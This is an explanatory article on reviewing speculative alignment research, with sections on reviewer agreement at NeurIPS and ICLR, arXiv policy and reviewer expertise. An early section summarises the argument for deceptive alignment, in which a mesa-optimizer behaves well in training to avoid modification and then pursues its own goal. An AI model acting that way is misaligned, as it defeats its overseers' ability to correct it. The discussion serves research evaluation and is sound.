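# Quality control for speculative alignment research without an expert reviewer pool

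## What speculative alignment research is and why reviewers are scarce

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something, and measure how its behaviour shifts. Other work is conceptual and mainly produces arguments, definitions or frameworks. Conceptual work often concerns systems more capable than any that existed when it was written. Many of its central claims are therefore speculative, meaning that no experiment, proof or observation available now can settle them. Reviewers must still judge which of these papers deserve readers, money and follow-up work, but the reviewer pool (the people able and willing to make these judgments) is small.

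### Four kinds of claim in one paper

A single speculative paper usually contains claims of very different kinds. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), which supplied terms that alignment researchers still use, is a good example. It starts from the idea that training is a search, in which a learning algorithm looks through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well on an objective the programmers wrote down. The network it finds might itself search over plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Nobody wrote down the network's own objective, so it could agree with the programmers' objective on the training data and differ from it elsewhere. They call the problem of closing that gap the inner alignment problem.

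Hubinger and colleagues explain why the paper contains no experiments. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so producing one at the time would have taken an artificial set-up. There was also no precise general definition of "optimizer", and tools for looking inside networks were weak, so an experimenter could hardly have told whether a given network was one. In their conclusion, they call the work "still only speculative". Even so, a reviewer could have checked a fair amount of it.

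Some of its claims are provable. One is a conjecture about boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates: the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A proof or a single counterexample would settle this, though someone would first have to define an optimizer formally. Another claim is ready for checking at once. Imagine an agent that plays five rounds and wants to reach corner B, while its trainers want corner A. The first two rounds are training. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training rewrites its goal and it goes to A ever after. The agent cannot tell which round it is in, so all it can choose is a probability $p$ of going to B each time. Hubinger and colleagues give the best choice as $p \approx 0.61$. Under the rules as they state them, the expected number of visits to B is

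$$1-(1-p)^2+3p(1-p)^2.$$

If the agent visits B during training, it gets exactly one visit. With probability $(1-p)^2$ it gets through training unchanged, and then it visits B with probability $p$ in each of the three remaining rounds. The expected number of visits peaks at $p = 5/9$, or about 0.56. The paper gives a different figure without showing its working, so the difference may come from another reading of the rules. The paper's point holds either way, since choosing at random beats both always going to B and never going there. But a reviewer with no opinion about AI could have raised the question after ten minutes of calculation.

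Other claims were testable with the tools of 2019. Suppose that every door in a training maze is red and the agent earns a reward for reaching a door. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score will be the same either way. An experimenter can then put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and watch where it goes. A reviewer has to guard against reading too much into the result. An agent that chases red objects would show that a learned goal can differ from the intended one, but not that the agent is searching over plans internally, and Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, whatever its behaviour.

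The paper's most alarming claim, about deceptive alignment, rests on argument from premises. A mesa-optimizer might behave well in training only because it expects training to modify it otherwise, and then pursue its own objective once that threat has passed. Hubinger and colleagues propose three necessary conditions:

- the system has an objective that extends across updates to its parameters;
- it can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea which;
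- it expects the threat of modification to end.

In the five-round game, an agent that knows which round it is in gets three visits to B by behaving well twice, but only one by going there immediately. The arithmetic is trivial, and the argument depends entirely on its premises. A reviewer can ask whether the conclusion follows, whether a premise is missing, and how believable each premise is. On the first condition, the paper itself says it is unclear when training would favour such objectives.

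The paper also argues that far more objectives fit the training data by accident than fit it robustly, so the objective that gets locked in is probably a wrong one. A reviewer could question the step from "more numerous" to "more probable", because training does not draw objectives at random. The paper lists pressures in both directions, and nobody can work out their net effect by reasoning alone. Deception takes extra computation, so a penalty on running time would discourage it, but it may need a shorter description, which a bias towards simplicity would favour.

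Putting such an argument into symbols does not change its kind. At one point Hubinger and colleagues model why varied environments might favour mesa-optimizers. Training has $P$ units of optimization to spend, and building a network that can apply $x$ units of its own costs $f(x)$. Training must spread the remainder over $N$ different situations, while the network applies its own $x$ afresh in each, so each situation receives

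$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and search inside the network looks better. The algebra is correct, but the result depends on assuming that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, and the paper concedes that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

Judgments of importance come last. Hubinger and colleagues think the problem deserves study because so little is known about it, and they call pinning down the conditions for it "important and timely". They also grant that neither of the problems they describe is a concern if mesa-optimizers are very unlikely to arise. A reviewer can assess such a judgment only by comparing the work with other things researchers might do with their time. Whether others later build on the work is some evidence of its importance, but that evidence arrives years after an editor has to decide, and it partly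 reflects fashion.

The sorting is based on the systems of 2019, which the paper calls "current". As systems improve, a claim that could then be assessed only by argument may become testable by experiment.

### What review is for, and how it works

People expect review to do at least four jobs: catch errors, improve the work, direct readers to what is worth reading, and certify quality to outsiders, such as hiring committees and funders, who cannot judge the argument themselves. A review can do one of these jobs without doing the others. Comments in a private document can greatly improve a paper, but they don't certify its quality to people who never see them. Acceptance at a famous conference impresses outsiders even if the reviewers skipped the part about alignment. Checking the 0.61 figure by hand catches an error but doesn't show whether the paper is worth reading.

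Most of this reviewing happens at journals, machine-learning conferences and forums. At a journal, an editor reads each manuscript as it arrives, refuses some outright (desk rejection), and sends the rest to a few specialists. The author receives their reports and often revises the manuscript several times before the editor decides. A machine-learning conference works to a deadline. Organisers distribute thousands of submissions among reviewers, many of whom are authors themselves, and the reviewers return scores and comments. Authors have a short time to reply before the organisers accept or reject each paper. On a forum, the author publishes first, and interested readers then comment and vote. Nobody is obliged to read the piece, and it may never receive a verdict.

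### Why the pool is thin

The fullest early statement of the problem is *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. It names Hubinger and colleagues' paper as an example of work that is hard to get accepted at established venues. The author thought a big machine-learning conference would probably give useful reviews but would concentrate on short-term relevance to machine learning. On the Forum, feedback rarely went as deep as peer review. The only real review by knowledgeable people took place in private Google Docs. Other readers could try to guess how well a paper had been vetted from the names in its acknowledgements, which the author called "ridiculously roundabout".

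In their acknowledgements, Hubinger and colleagues thank thirteen people by name for comments on drafts, including the prominent alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Rohin Shah. The field was so small that an editor looking for independent reviewers in 2019 would have found many of the obvious candidates already on that list.

Alignment researchers are also not all qualified to review one another's work. To judge all of that one paper, a reviewer would want some complexity theory for the circuit conjecture, decision theory for the gambling agent, practical knowledge of how networks train, and enough philosophy to notice a missing premise. The 2021 post makes a similar point about the field. Its author doubted anyone could yet write a unified textbook, because the fundamentals differ so much from one research direction to the next.

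Anonymity also fails in a field this small. The post's author recalls colleagues in a doctoral laboratory identifying the writers of supposedly anonymous papers, and learning to identify the few reviewers who knew enough to examine a paper closely. This probably makes reviewers more polite towards friends and well-known names. The author expected the community's habits of open criticism to limit this, citing the polite disagreement on the Forum every day. That is weak evidence, because leaving an optional comment differs from signing a recommendation to reject a colleague's paper.

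Incentives also keep reviewers scarce. Reviewing is mostly unpaid, and carefully reviewing a long, unfamiliar argument can take an open-ended amount of time. One commenter on the post said that reviewers put the job off for weeks or months for this reason, and suggested booking them for a two-hour call to read and discuss the paper together. Researchers who have since returned to the subject add that a four-month wait counts as good at established venues, and that reviewers from outside alignment often complain about side issues. Machine-learning venues also favour papers that improve a score on an accepted benchmark, and a paper whose product is a definition has no score to report. Authors therefore send these venues other work or nothing, so the venues never build up reviewers for conceptual work.

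The post's remedy was an open-access journal. Its board would have one editor from each large alignment laboratory and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from another part of the field. Authors would explain how their work helps align AI systems and submit a separate document on any danger in publishing it. The journal would publish each paper with its reviews and the reviewers' names.

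Commenters were divided over starting a new journal. The sceptics mostly worried about certification, because publication in a new journal carries little prestige. One recalled safety researchers dismissing papers because they had appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another feared that a separate venue would isolate the field from mainstream AI research and do little for its members' careers. The most detailed objection was that a journal would be premature. This commenter said that conferences had begun to add safety keywords, and that each accepted author would become a reviewer under that keyword the next year, so the reviewer pool would grow by itself. The same commenter guessed that only about two great papers a year failed to get into top AI venues, and wanted that number above twenty before anyone started a journal.

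These are one person's estimates from 2021, and they count only papers already recognised as great, so they are weak evidence about an author with no friends in the field whose argument nobody competent has read. The sceptics make a strong case about certification but a much weaker one about feedback, and one of them agreed that a system for giving public feedback, especially to newcomers, was worth trying. A group has since set out to build the Alignment Journal, a dedicated venue with paid reviewers.

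### arXiv's limits

Authors without a suitable venue have long been able to use arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers before or instead of formally publishing them. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission meets scholarly standards and is of interest to its discipline, but they do not review it or give feedback. arXiv has mattered for conceptual alignment work because papers there are easy to find and cite, whatever conference reviewers think of them.

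In October 2025 arXiv narrowed that route for computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. arXiv attributed the change to generative AI, which it said had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those "not introducing new research results", 404 Media reported. According to The Decoder, the formal rules changed little, because arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper and moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are exempt.

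Much therefore depends on whether a moderator classifies a paper as research or as a position paper. The paper by Hubinger and colleagues could be read as either, because it introduces definitions and a framework but reports no experiment and argues for a view about where danger lies. If a moderator reads such a paper as a position paper, its author needs peer review to post it on arXiv, and authors often turn to arXiv because they lack suitable peer review.

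The rule may also target the wrong papers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, Antoniak (2026) ran two detection methods over review papers and other papers on arXiv. Machine-written text was more common among the reviews, but machine-written papers of other kinds outnumbered machine-written reviews almost six to one. The rule also burdens some categories more than others, and Computers & Society could lose half its papers.

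A wider limit followed on October 1, 2026. Each submitter to arXiv may now send in two papers per calendar month and have three active at once, across all subjects. In the repository's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Avasthi (2026), a critic of both rules, objects that the cap limits the flow of science to what volunteers have time to moderate, regardless of how much good work is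 being done.

The cap itself will rarely affect most conceptual researchers, since few of them finish three papers in a month. How submissions are counted matters more. Rejected submissions count towards the two, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted in a summary of the policy, but papers that a co-author submits do not. A lone author whose essay is rejected as a position paper has therefore used half the month's allowance, while someone with collaborators can have them submit some of the papers. Gault reports that since January 2026 first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, which favours people who already know someone in the field. Previously, an academic email address was enough.

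## How much reviewers agree and what agreement shows

Requiring peer review before a position paper can go on arXiv makes sense only if readers can learn something about the paper from the fact that it passed. That depends on how reliable and how valid reviewers' verdicts are. Verdicts are reliable to the extent that independent reviewers of the same work agree, and valid to the extent that they reflect the quality reviewers are trying to judge.

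A review process can be perfectly reliable without measuring quality. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that both pick papers by counting their references. Their choices would always match, whatever the papers' quality. An AI reviewer that gave a paper the same score on every run could have the same fault. But verdicts that vary widely between reviewers can't track quality closely either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) compares this with taking a temperature twice. A doctor can trust a thermometer if its readings differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C. On the usual statistical assumptions, a verdict's correlation with true quality cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A single review at one large conference now has a reliability of roughly 0.19, which limits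 that correlation to about 0.44.

### Three measures of agreement

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and 166 papers went through both.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
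| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. The committees gave the same verdict on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74%. Much of that comes free, because both committees rejected about three papers in four. Two committees deciding by weighted coin tosses, with the same acceptance rates, would have agreed on

$$0.259 \times 0.265 + 0.741 \times 0.735 \approx 0.613,$$

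or 61% of papers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the reviewers filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} \approx 0.33.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Percent agreement and kappa differ most when acceptance is rare. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, one set of committees picked 29 for a talk or short "spotlight" and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on 95% of papers because nearly every paper was on neither list, but kappa was only 0.08.

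For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose that each score is the sum of something all reviewers see in the paper and something peculiar to the one reviewer. The ICC is the first part's share of the variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between papers}}{\text{variance between papers} + \text{variance among reviews of one paper}}.$$

An ICC of 0.34 means that about a third of the variation in scores comes from differences between papers and the rest from differences between reviewers. It is also roughly the expected correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen reviewers. The ICC depends on how much the papers vary, so it can fall when papers become more alike, even if reviewers judge as they did before.

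### The NeurIPS experiments

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment. Each paper went to two groups, each with its own reviewers, area chair (who runs the discussion and recommends a decision) and senior area chair. Neither group knew about the other. Authors knew about both and had instructions to answer each set of reviews separately.

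| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Acceptances, both committees counted | 87 | 401 |
| Kept by the other committee | 44 (50.6%) | 198 (49.4%) |
| Reversed by the other committee | 43 (49.4%) | 203 (50.6%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

People often quote these results wrongly. "The committees disagreed on a quarter of papers" and "half the accepted papers would have changed" both describe the same 43 split decisions in 2014, but the first divides them by all papers and the second by acceptances. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that 50.6% is also easy to misread, because it is the share of acceptances *kept* in 2014 and the share *reversed* in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0% for the split decisions, though 43 out of 166 is 25.9%.

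The "half" is a rough figure for 2014 because it rests on so few acceptances. A Bayesian analysis by Cortes and Lawrence puts the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept anywhere from 38% to the low 60s. The 2021 figure is firmer, but it slightly overstates agreement because it counts as agreements the 118 of 882 papers that authors withdrew after seeing reviews. Among the 764 papers that got decisions, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the process had become noisier.

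Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. In 48% of answers, the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In another 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits were more serious because one committee had found close prior work, a wrong proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but their verdicts conflicted, so unanimity among three or four reviewers is weaker evidence than it feels to an author.

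Reviewers disagreed especially often about a paper's social consequences. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The reviewers were deciding whether a problem deserved attention, which is also a large part of judging an alignment argument.

### Journals and grant panels

Evidence from other fields is older and much larger. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. The kappa is lower than at NeurIPS partly because it measures agreement between single reviewers, while the NeurIPS experiments compared whole committees. Larger studies found less agreement, and so did studies that described their rating scale. Bornmann and colleagues suspect publication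 bias, in which small studies that find low agreement don't seem interesting enough to publish. If they are right, the mean ICC of 0.34 is too high. An average that gives large studies more weight puts it at 0.23.

Grant reviewers also seem to agree little. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers judge proposals to the US National Science Foundation and concluded that winning a grant depended substantially on chance. Pier and colleagues (2018) had many reviewers score the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement among the reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues assembled 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers. Most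 of it was specific to the pairing of reviewer and application, so training harsh reviewers to score more leniently would change little.

Low figures like these do not always mean that reviewers judge very differently. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) made this point in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, partly in reply to Pier and colleagues' result. If a study includes only strong applications, the applications differ little in quality, so the ICC can drop to zero with no change in how reviewers judge. According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, seven earlier studies had reported ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50, several of them for a narrow band such as the top 18% of applications. Analyses of the full range gave about 0.6, but those ICCs are for several reviewers' combined scores, which makes them higher than ICCs for single reviews.

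In the Norwegian data, for example, reviewers for one funder, the Foundation Dam, differed least in absolute terms, by 0.54 points from the application's average on a seven-point scale. Yet Dam had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its applications all scored close together. At the Kavli Trust, reviewers differed by a full point, but the ICC was higher, at 0.26.

Agreement also depends on a paper's quality. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This is partly because the good applications were near the cut-off, where small differences in scores can change the decision. Editors face the same problem, so they can expect more help in rejecting weak papers than in choosing among good ones.

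Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), however, report high agreement among reviewers in a large European fellowship programme in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. They suggest that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain this agreement.

None of these studies reports agreement for philosophy on its own. Bornmann and colleagues had no humanities category at all. They found no difference between the disciplines they did have, which fits the view of the sociologist Stephen Cole that all fields lack consensus at the research frontier. The nearest evidence comes from grants, and it conflicts:

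- In their survey, Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite a reliability of 0.21 for single reviews in the humanities and social sciences, against 0.19 in the sciences.
- Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund, where reliability was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences.
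- Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and natural science, a gap of about 13% of the average disagreement.

The last two results may both be right. If humanities proposals vary more in quality and also divide reviewers more, absolute disagreement and the ICC can rise together. Hesselberg and colleagues also warn that their result reflects how one research council runs its humanities panels. The grant data are therefore not good evidence that reviewers of conceptual arguments agree much less than reviewers of experiments. The comparison is loose, though, because a grant proposal describes planned work and a philosophy paper is a finished argument. The reviews of alignment papers that funders have commissioned, discussed later, are a closer comparison.

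### Two studies of ICLR that seem to conflict

ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and scores, so researchers can estimate reviewer agreement without running an experiment. Two papers did so in 2026 and reached conclusions that look contradictory.

Huang studied how often a new committee would reverse a decision, using 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers themselves, simulated two committees for each paper, and converted their scores into decisions. With each year's actual number of reviewers, the simulated committees disagreed on about 20–25% of papers. Disagreement showed no robust trend, since the estimated rise of 0.25 percentage points a year was well within noise.

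Holding the committee at two reviewers gives a steeper rise, 0.62 points a year. The difference is partly because ICLR went from about three reviews per paper to four in 2021, which offset some of the increase. Another reason is that more authors now withdraw after bad reviews, leaving a higher proportion of close calls. When Huang put withdrawn papers back in, about two-thirds of the rise disappeared. Huang also tested the method on NeurIPS 2021. With four reviewers, it predicted that committees would split on 21.9% of papers, but the real committees split on 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably somewhat too optimistic.

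*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) examines the scores reviewers gave before they saw authors' replies or discussed the submission. It covers the 2023 to 2027 conferences, over which the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. It estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper fell every year, from 0.27 to 0.19.

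The variance among reviews of one paper fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49. These figures give an ICC of 0.24 for 2023 and 0.19 for 2025, so the drop is the narrow-range effect again: the papers' scores had moved closer together. (These ICCs are correlations between recorded scores, which run a little below the estimates for underlying readings.) High scores had become rarer, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal values on either side of the acceptance line. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the submissions had become more middling or reviewers had grown reluctant to give top marks.

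The two papers mostly measure different things. Huang found no trend in final scores, and neither did Arbuzov and colleagues when they looked at final scores from 2018 to 2025. Reviewers raise many scores between the first round and the last, mainly on papers that end up accepted. This widens the gap between accepted and rejected papers and hides how weakly the first-round scores separated them. The records do not show whether a raised score helped get the paper accepted or merely followed the decision, so stable final scores are poor evidence that judgment has been stable. The periods also differ, since Arbuzov and colleagues have only early scores for 2026 and 2027.

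In simulations fitted to ICLR review scores, the chance of rejecting a paper that belonged in the top tenth rose from one in eight in 2023 to one in four in 2027. Between 2026 and 2027, the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points. Noisier scores explain only 0.7 points of that drop, and most of it came from changes in the review setup. ICLR cut its rating scale from six levels to four, and papers had about three reviews each by early November 2026, down from nearly four.

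### Agreement after discussion

Reviewers agree more after they discuss a paper. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 afterwards. This increase alone doesn't show that discussion made the reviews more accurate, because reviewers can also converge when one gives way to the other.

Arbuzov and colleagues tried to isolate that second possibility. They simulated papers of known quality and changed the simulated scores as real reviewers had changed theirs, using no information about the papers beyond the scores. Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%, probably because almost all the changes were upward. Reviewers raised half of the scores that were far below their colleagues' but lowered only one in twenty of those that were far above. A lone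 low score can mean that one reviewer noticed a problem, and raising it to match the others discards that information.

The simulation shows that discussion can raise agreement while worsening selection, but not that real discussions do, because a real author may correct a reviewer's mistake. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives better evidence. If discussion brought reviewers closer to the truth, the scores of two separate committees should have moved closer together. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, which is almost no change. Some authors put more effort into replying to the friendlier committee, which may have hidden a small gain. Pina and colleagues describe earlier research on grant panels that also found discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable.

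An editor who wants to know how far reviewers agree should record their scores before they see one another's reports. Discussion among the reviewers may still be worthwhile, since it can reveal errors and help the author.

### How many reviewers a reliable verdict takes

Averaging several reviews helps because personal deviations partly cancel. With $k$ independent reviews, the variance between papers stays the same while the variance due to reviewers shrinks by a factor of $k$. If a single review has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ reviews has reliability

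$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For ICLR's 0.19, three reviews give

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.19}{1 + 2 \times 0.19} = \frac{0.57}{1.38} \approx 0.41.$$

Solving for $k$ gives the number of reviews needed to reach a target $R$:

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.81}{0.19 \times 0.2} \approx 17.$$

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the reliability of a single review from the correlation between committees, and this reveals a problem in the 2014 analysis. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variance in a reviewer's score, after adjusting for generally harsh or generous reviewers, came from the paper. They thought this was consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each average combined at least three reviews, and averages of three reviews with a reliability of 0.50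 should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for a single review. Members of the same committee may have influenced one another, so that their shared opinion was included in the estimate of the paper's quality. Huang does the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 if committees had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three.

| Source of the estimate | One review | Average of three | Reviews needed for 0.8 |
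|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027, first round | 0.19 | 0.41 | 17 |
| NeurIPS 2014, worked backwards | 0.29 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Journals, mean of 48 studies | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |

Even the best of these rows, which requires 17 independent reviewers, is out of reach for conceptual alignment research. That is more than even the 13 people who commented on Hubinger and colleagues' drafts. Arbuzov and colleagues assume three hours per review, so 17 reviews would take 51 hours of experts' time per paper. A long conceptual argument probably takes longer to review.

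Reviewers' lack of independence is a bigger problem than their cost. The formula counts whatever reviewers share as quality. In a small field where reviewers trained together and read the same forum, they will share some mistakes. Averaging more of their reviews will make the result look more reliable without removing those mistakes or making it more valid. A reviewer from a different tradition might lower measured agreement but still improve the judgment.

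ICLR's figure may not carry over to a small journal. If submissions ranged from excellent to hopeless, reviewers would agree more than they do at a conference where most papers are close to the acceptance threshold. An editor could then use two or three reviews to reject the clearly weak papers and seek any extra reviews for the doubtful ones. Ranking the good papers finely would waste scarce reviewers' time.

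But the arithmetic applies only to verdicts. If one reviewer finds a counterexample to a conjecture, the editor doesn't need sixteen more opinions, because anyone competent can check it. The same goes for a miscalculated probability or a missing premise. A field with few reviewers therefore has a strong reason to ask them for specific, checkable objections and put less weight on an overall score. The formula still applies in full to judgments of a paper's importance, which remain a matter of opinion.

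### Does disagreement make review worthless?

Some people conclude from results like these that peer review is a lottery and might as well be abolished. This argument depends on four premises: reviewers disagree a great deal, their disagreement is error, verdicts with that much error carry no information about quality, and review provides nothing but verdicts.

The first premise is largely true, since single reviews agree weakly in every large data set above except the Marie Curie one. But the NeurIPS committees still agreed at well above chance. An accepted paper had about a 50% chance of acceptance by the other committee, while a rejected paper had about a 15% chance in 2021.

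The second is only partly true. Reviewers with different expertise should notice different things, and Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who see very high agreement as a sign that an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike. Cortes and Lawrence add that, if a process is going to make mistakes, inconsistent ones may be better than consistent ones, which would reject the same kind of paper every time. That matters for unfashionable conceptual work, whose authors can then try again elsewhere. This argument doesn't excuse the committee that missed a wrong proof, and many splits were arbitrary choices between similar papers.

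The third premise matters most, and testing it requires evidence about what happened to papers later. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no detectable relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Even so, one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. For accepted papers, answers to a separate yes-or-no question about potential impact correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence, at 0.25, perhaps because clear papers inspire confidence and also attract citations.

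The narrow-range effect also explains some of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers, since the accepted papers had all scored well. The same issue arises in the dispute over grants. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, found that among projects funded by the National Institutes of Health, those with better review scores later produced more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for the best-scoring grants only and found that scores in that group predicted productivity poorly. Both findings can be right if scores separate good proposals from mediocre ones but fail among the very good, which is where a funder with little money has to choose. Guthrie and colleagues, surveying the wider literature, call peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

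These studies all measure validity by later output or attention. Citation counts rise with clarity, fashion and author fame as well as quality, and there are none for projects that never got funded. They are an even weaker measure of quality for speculative papers, because an argument about future systems can be cited for years before anyone finds out whether it was right.

The same reviewer score may mean different things in different research areas of one conference. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, compared ICLR papers with nearly identical average scores. Near a score of 5.0, ICLR accepted 52.6% of papers in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured. Those are the extremes; in 2026 the typical gap between two topics at that score was about six percentage points. Area chairs may have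 had good reasons for some of these differences, but an outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether they did.

Reviewers' verdicts carry some information, mostly about which papers are poor, but too little to rank the good ones. The third premise is therefore false as stated, though this weaker version of it holds. Hiring committees and funders read far too much into a single acceptance or rejection when they treat it as a measurement of a researcher's quality.

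The fourth premise, that review improves nothing, is false. Reviewers at NeurIPS found incorrect proofs and prior work that papers had missed, and these findings were useful whatever the other committee decided. The experiments can't support the premise because they compared scores and decisions and did not measure how much the papers improved.

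## Reviewer expertise and what happens when it does not fit

A reviewer needs at least three kinds of expertise: the ability to follow a proof well enough to find errors, enough knowledge of the literature to recognize an idea that has already been published, and the judgment to tell whether the paper matters. Expertise mismatch, a gap between what a reviewer knows and what the work requires, can affect one of these without affecting the others.

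A logician could check the circuit conjecture and the argument for deceptive alignment in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, but might not know which of its definitions are new. A machine-learning researcher would know the earlier work on how networks train and generalise, but may have little practice at analysing long prose arguments and may judge importance by whether benchmark scores improve. Someone who has worked on alignment for years has probably thought harder than either about which problems would matter if AI systems became far more capable, but may be unable to check a proof about circuits and may have missed last year's results on training. The next section describes a funder's attempt in 2016 to combine reviewers of different kinds.

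Most studies measure expertise more crudely, by how close a reviewer's own work is to the work under review. This mainly captures the second ability, knowledge of the prior work.

### Closer experts give lower scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for short proposals on endocrine disease and received 150. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators. Some had published on the disease, some had only co-authors who had, and some had no link to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. To measure how far each proposal was from an evaluator's own work, a librarian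 tagged the proposals with the standard keywords that index medical papers, and Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on the evaluator's publications.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest and most distant evaluators differed by about one point, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 across all scores. Because proposals were assigned at random, differences in their quality can't explain the gap.

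Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for why reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. They favour the explanation that experts notice more, and much of what only an expert notices is faults. A proposal's merits are often plain to any reader, but it takes expertise to see why it might not work. The second explanation is that distant reviewers were simply less sure, but then their scores should have scattered more widely around the same average, and the scatter was the same at every distance. The third is that close reviewers were marking down rivals, but then the penalty should have jumped for the very closest work, or for close work that was also novel. Instead it grew steadily with closeness and didn't depend on novelty.

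This is plausible, but the experiment had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so it can't show that the lower scores were more accurate. It does show that the choice of reviewer matters. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores would have moved each one by an average of 32 places, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals. Part of the movement is noise, since a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable.

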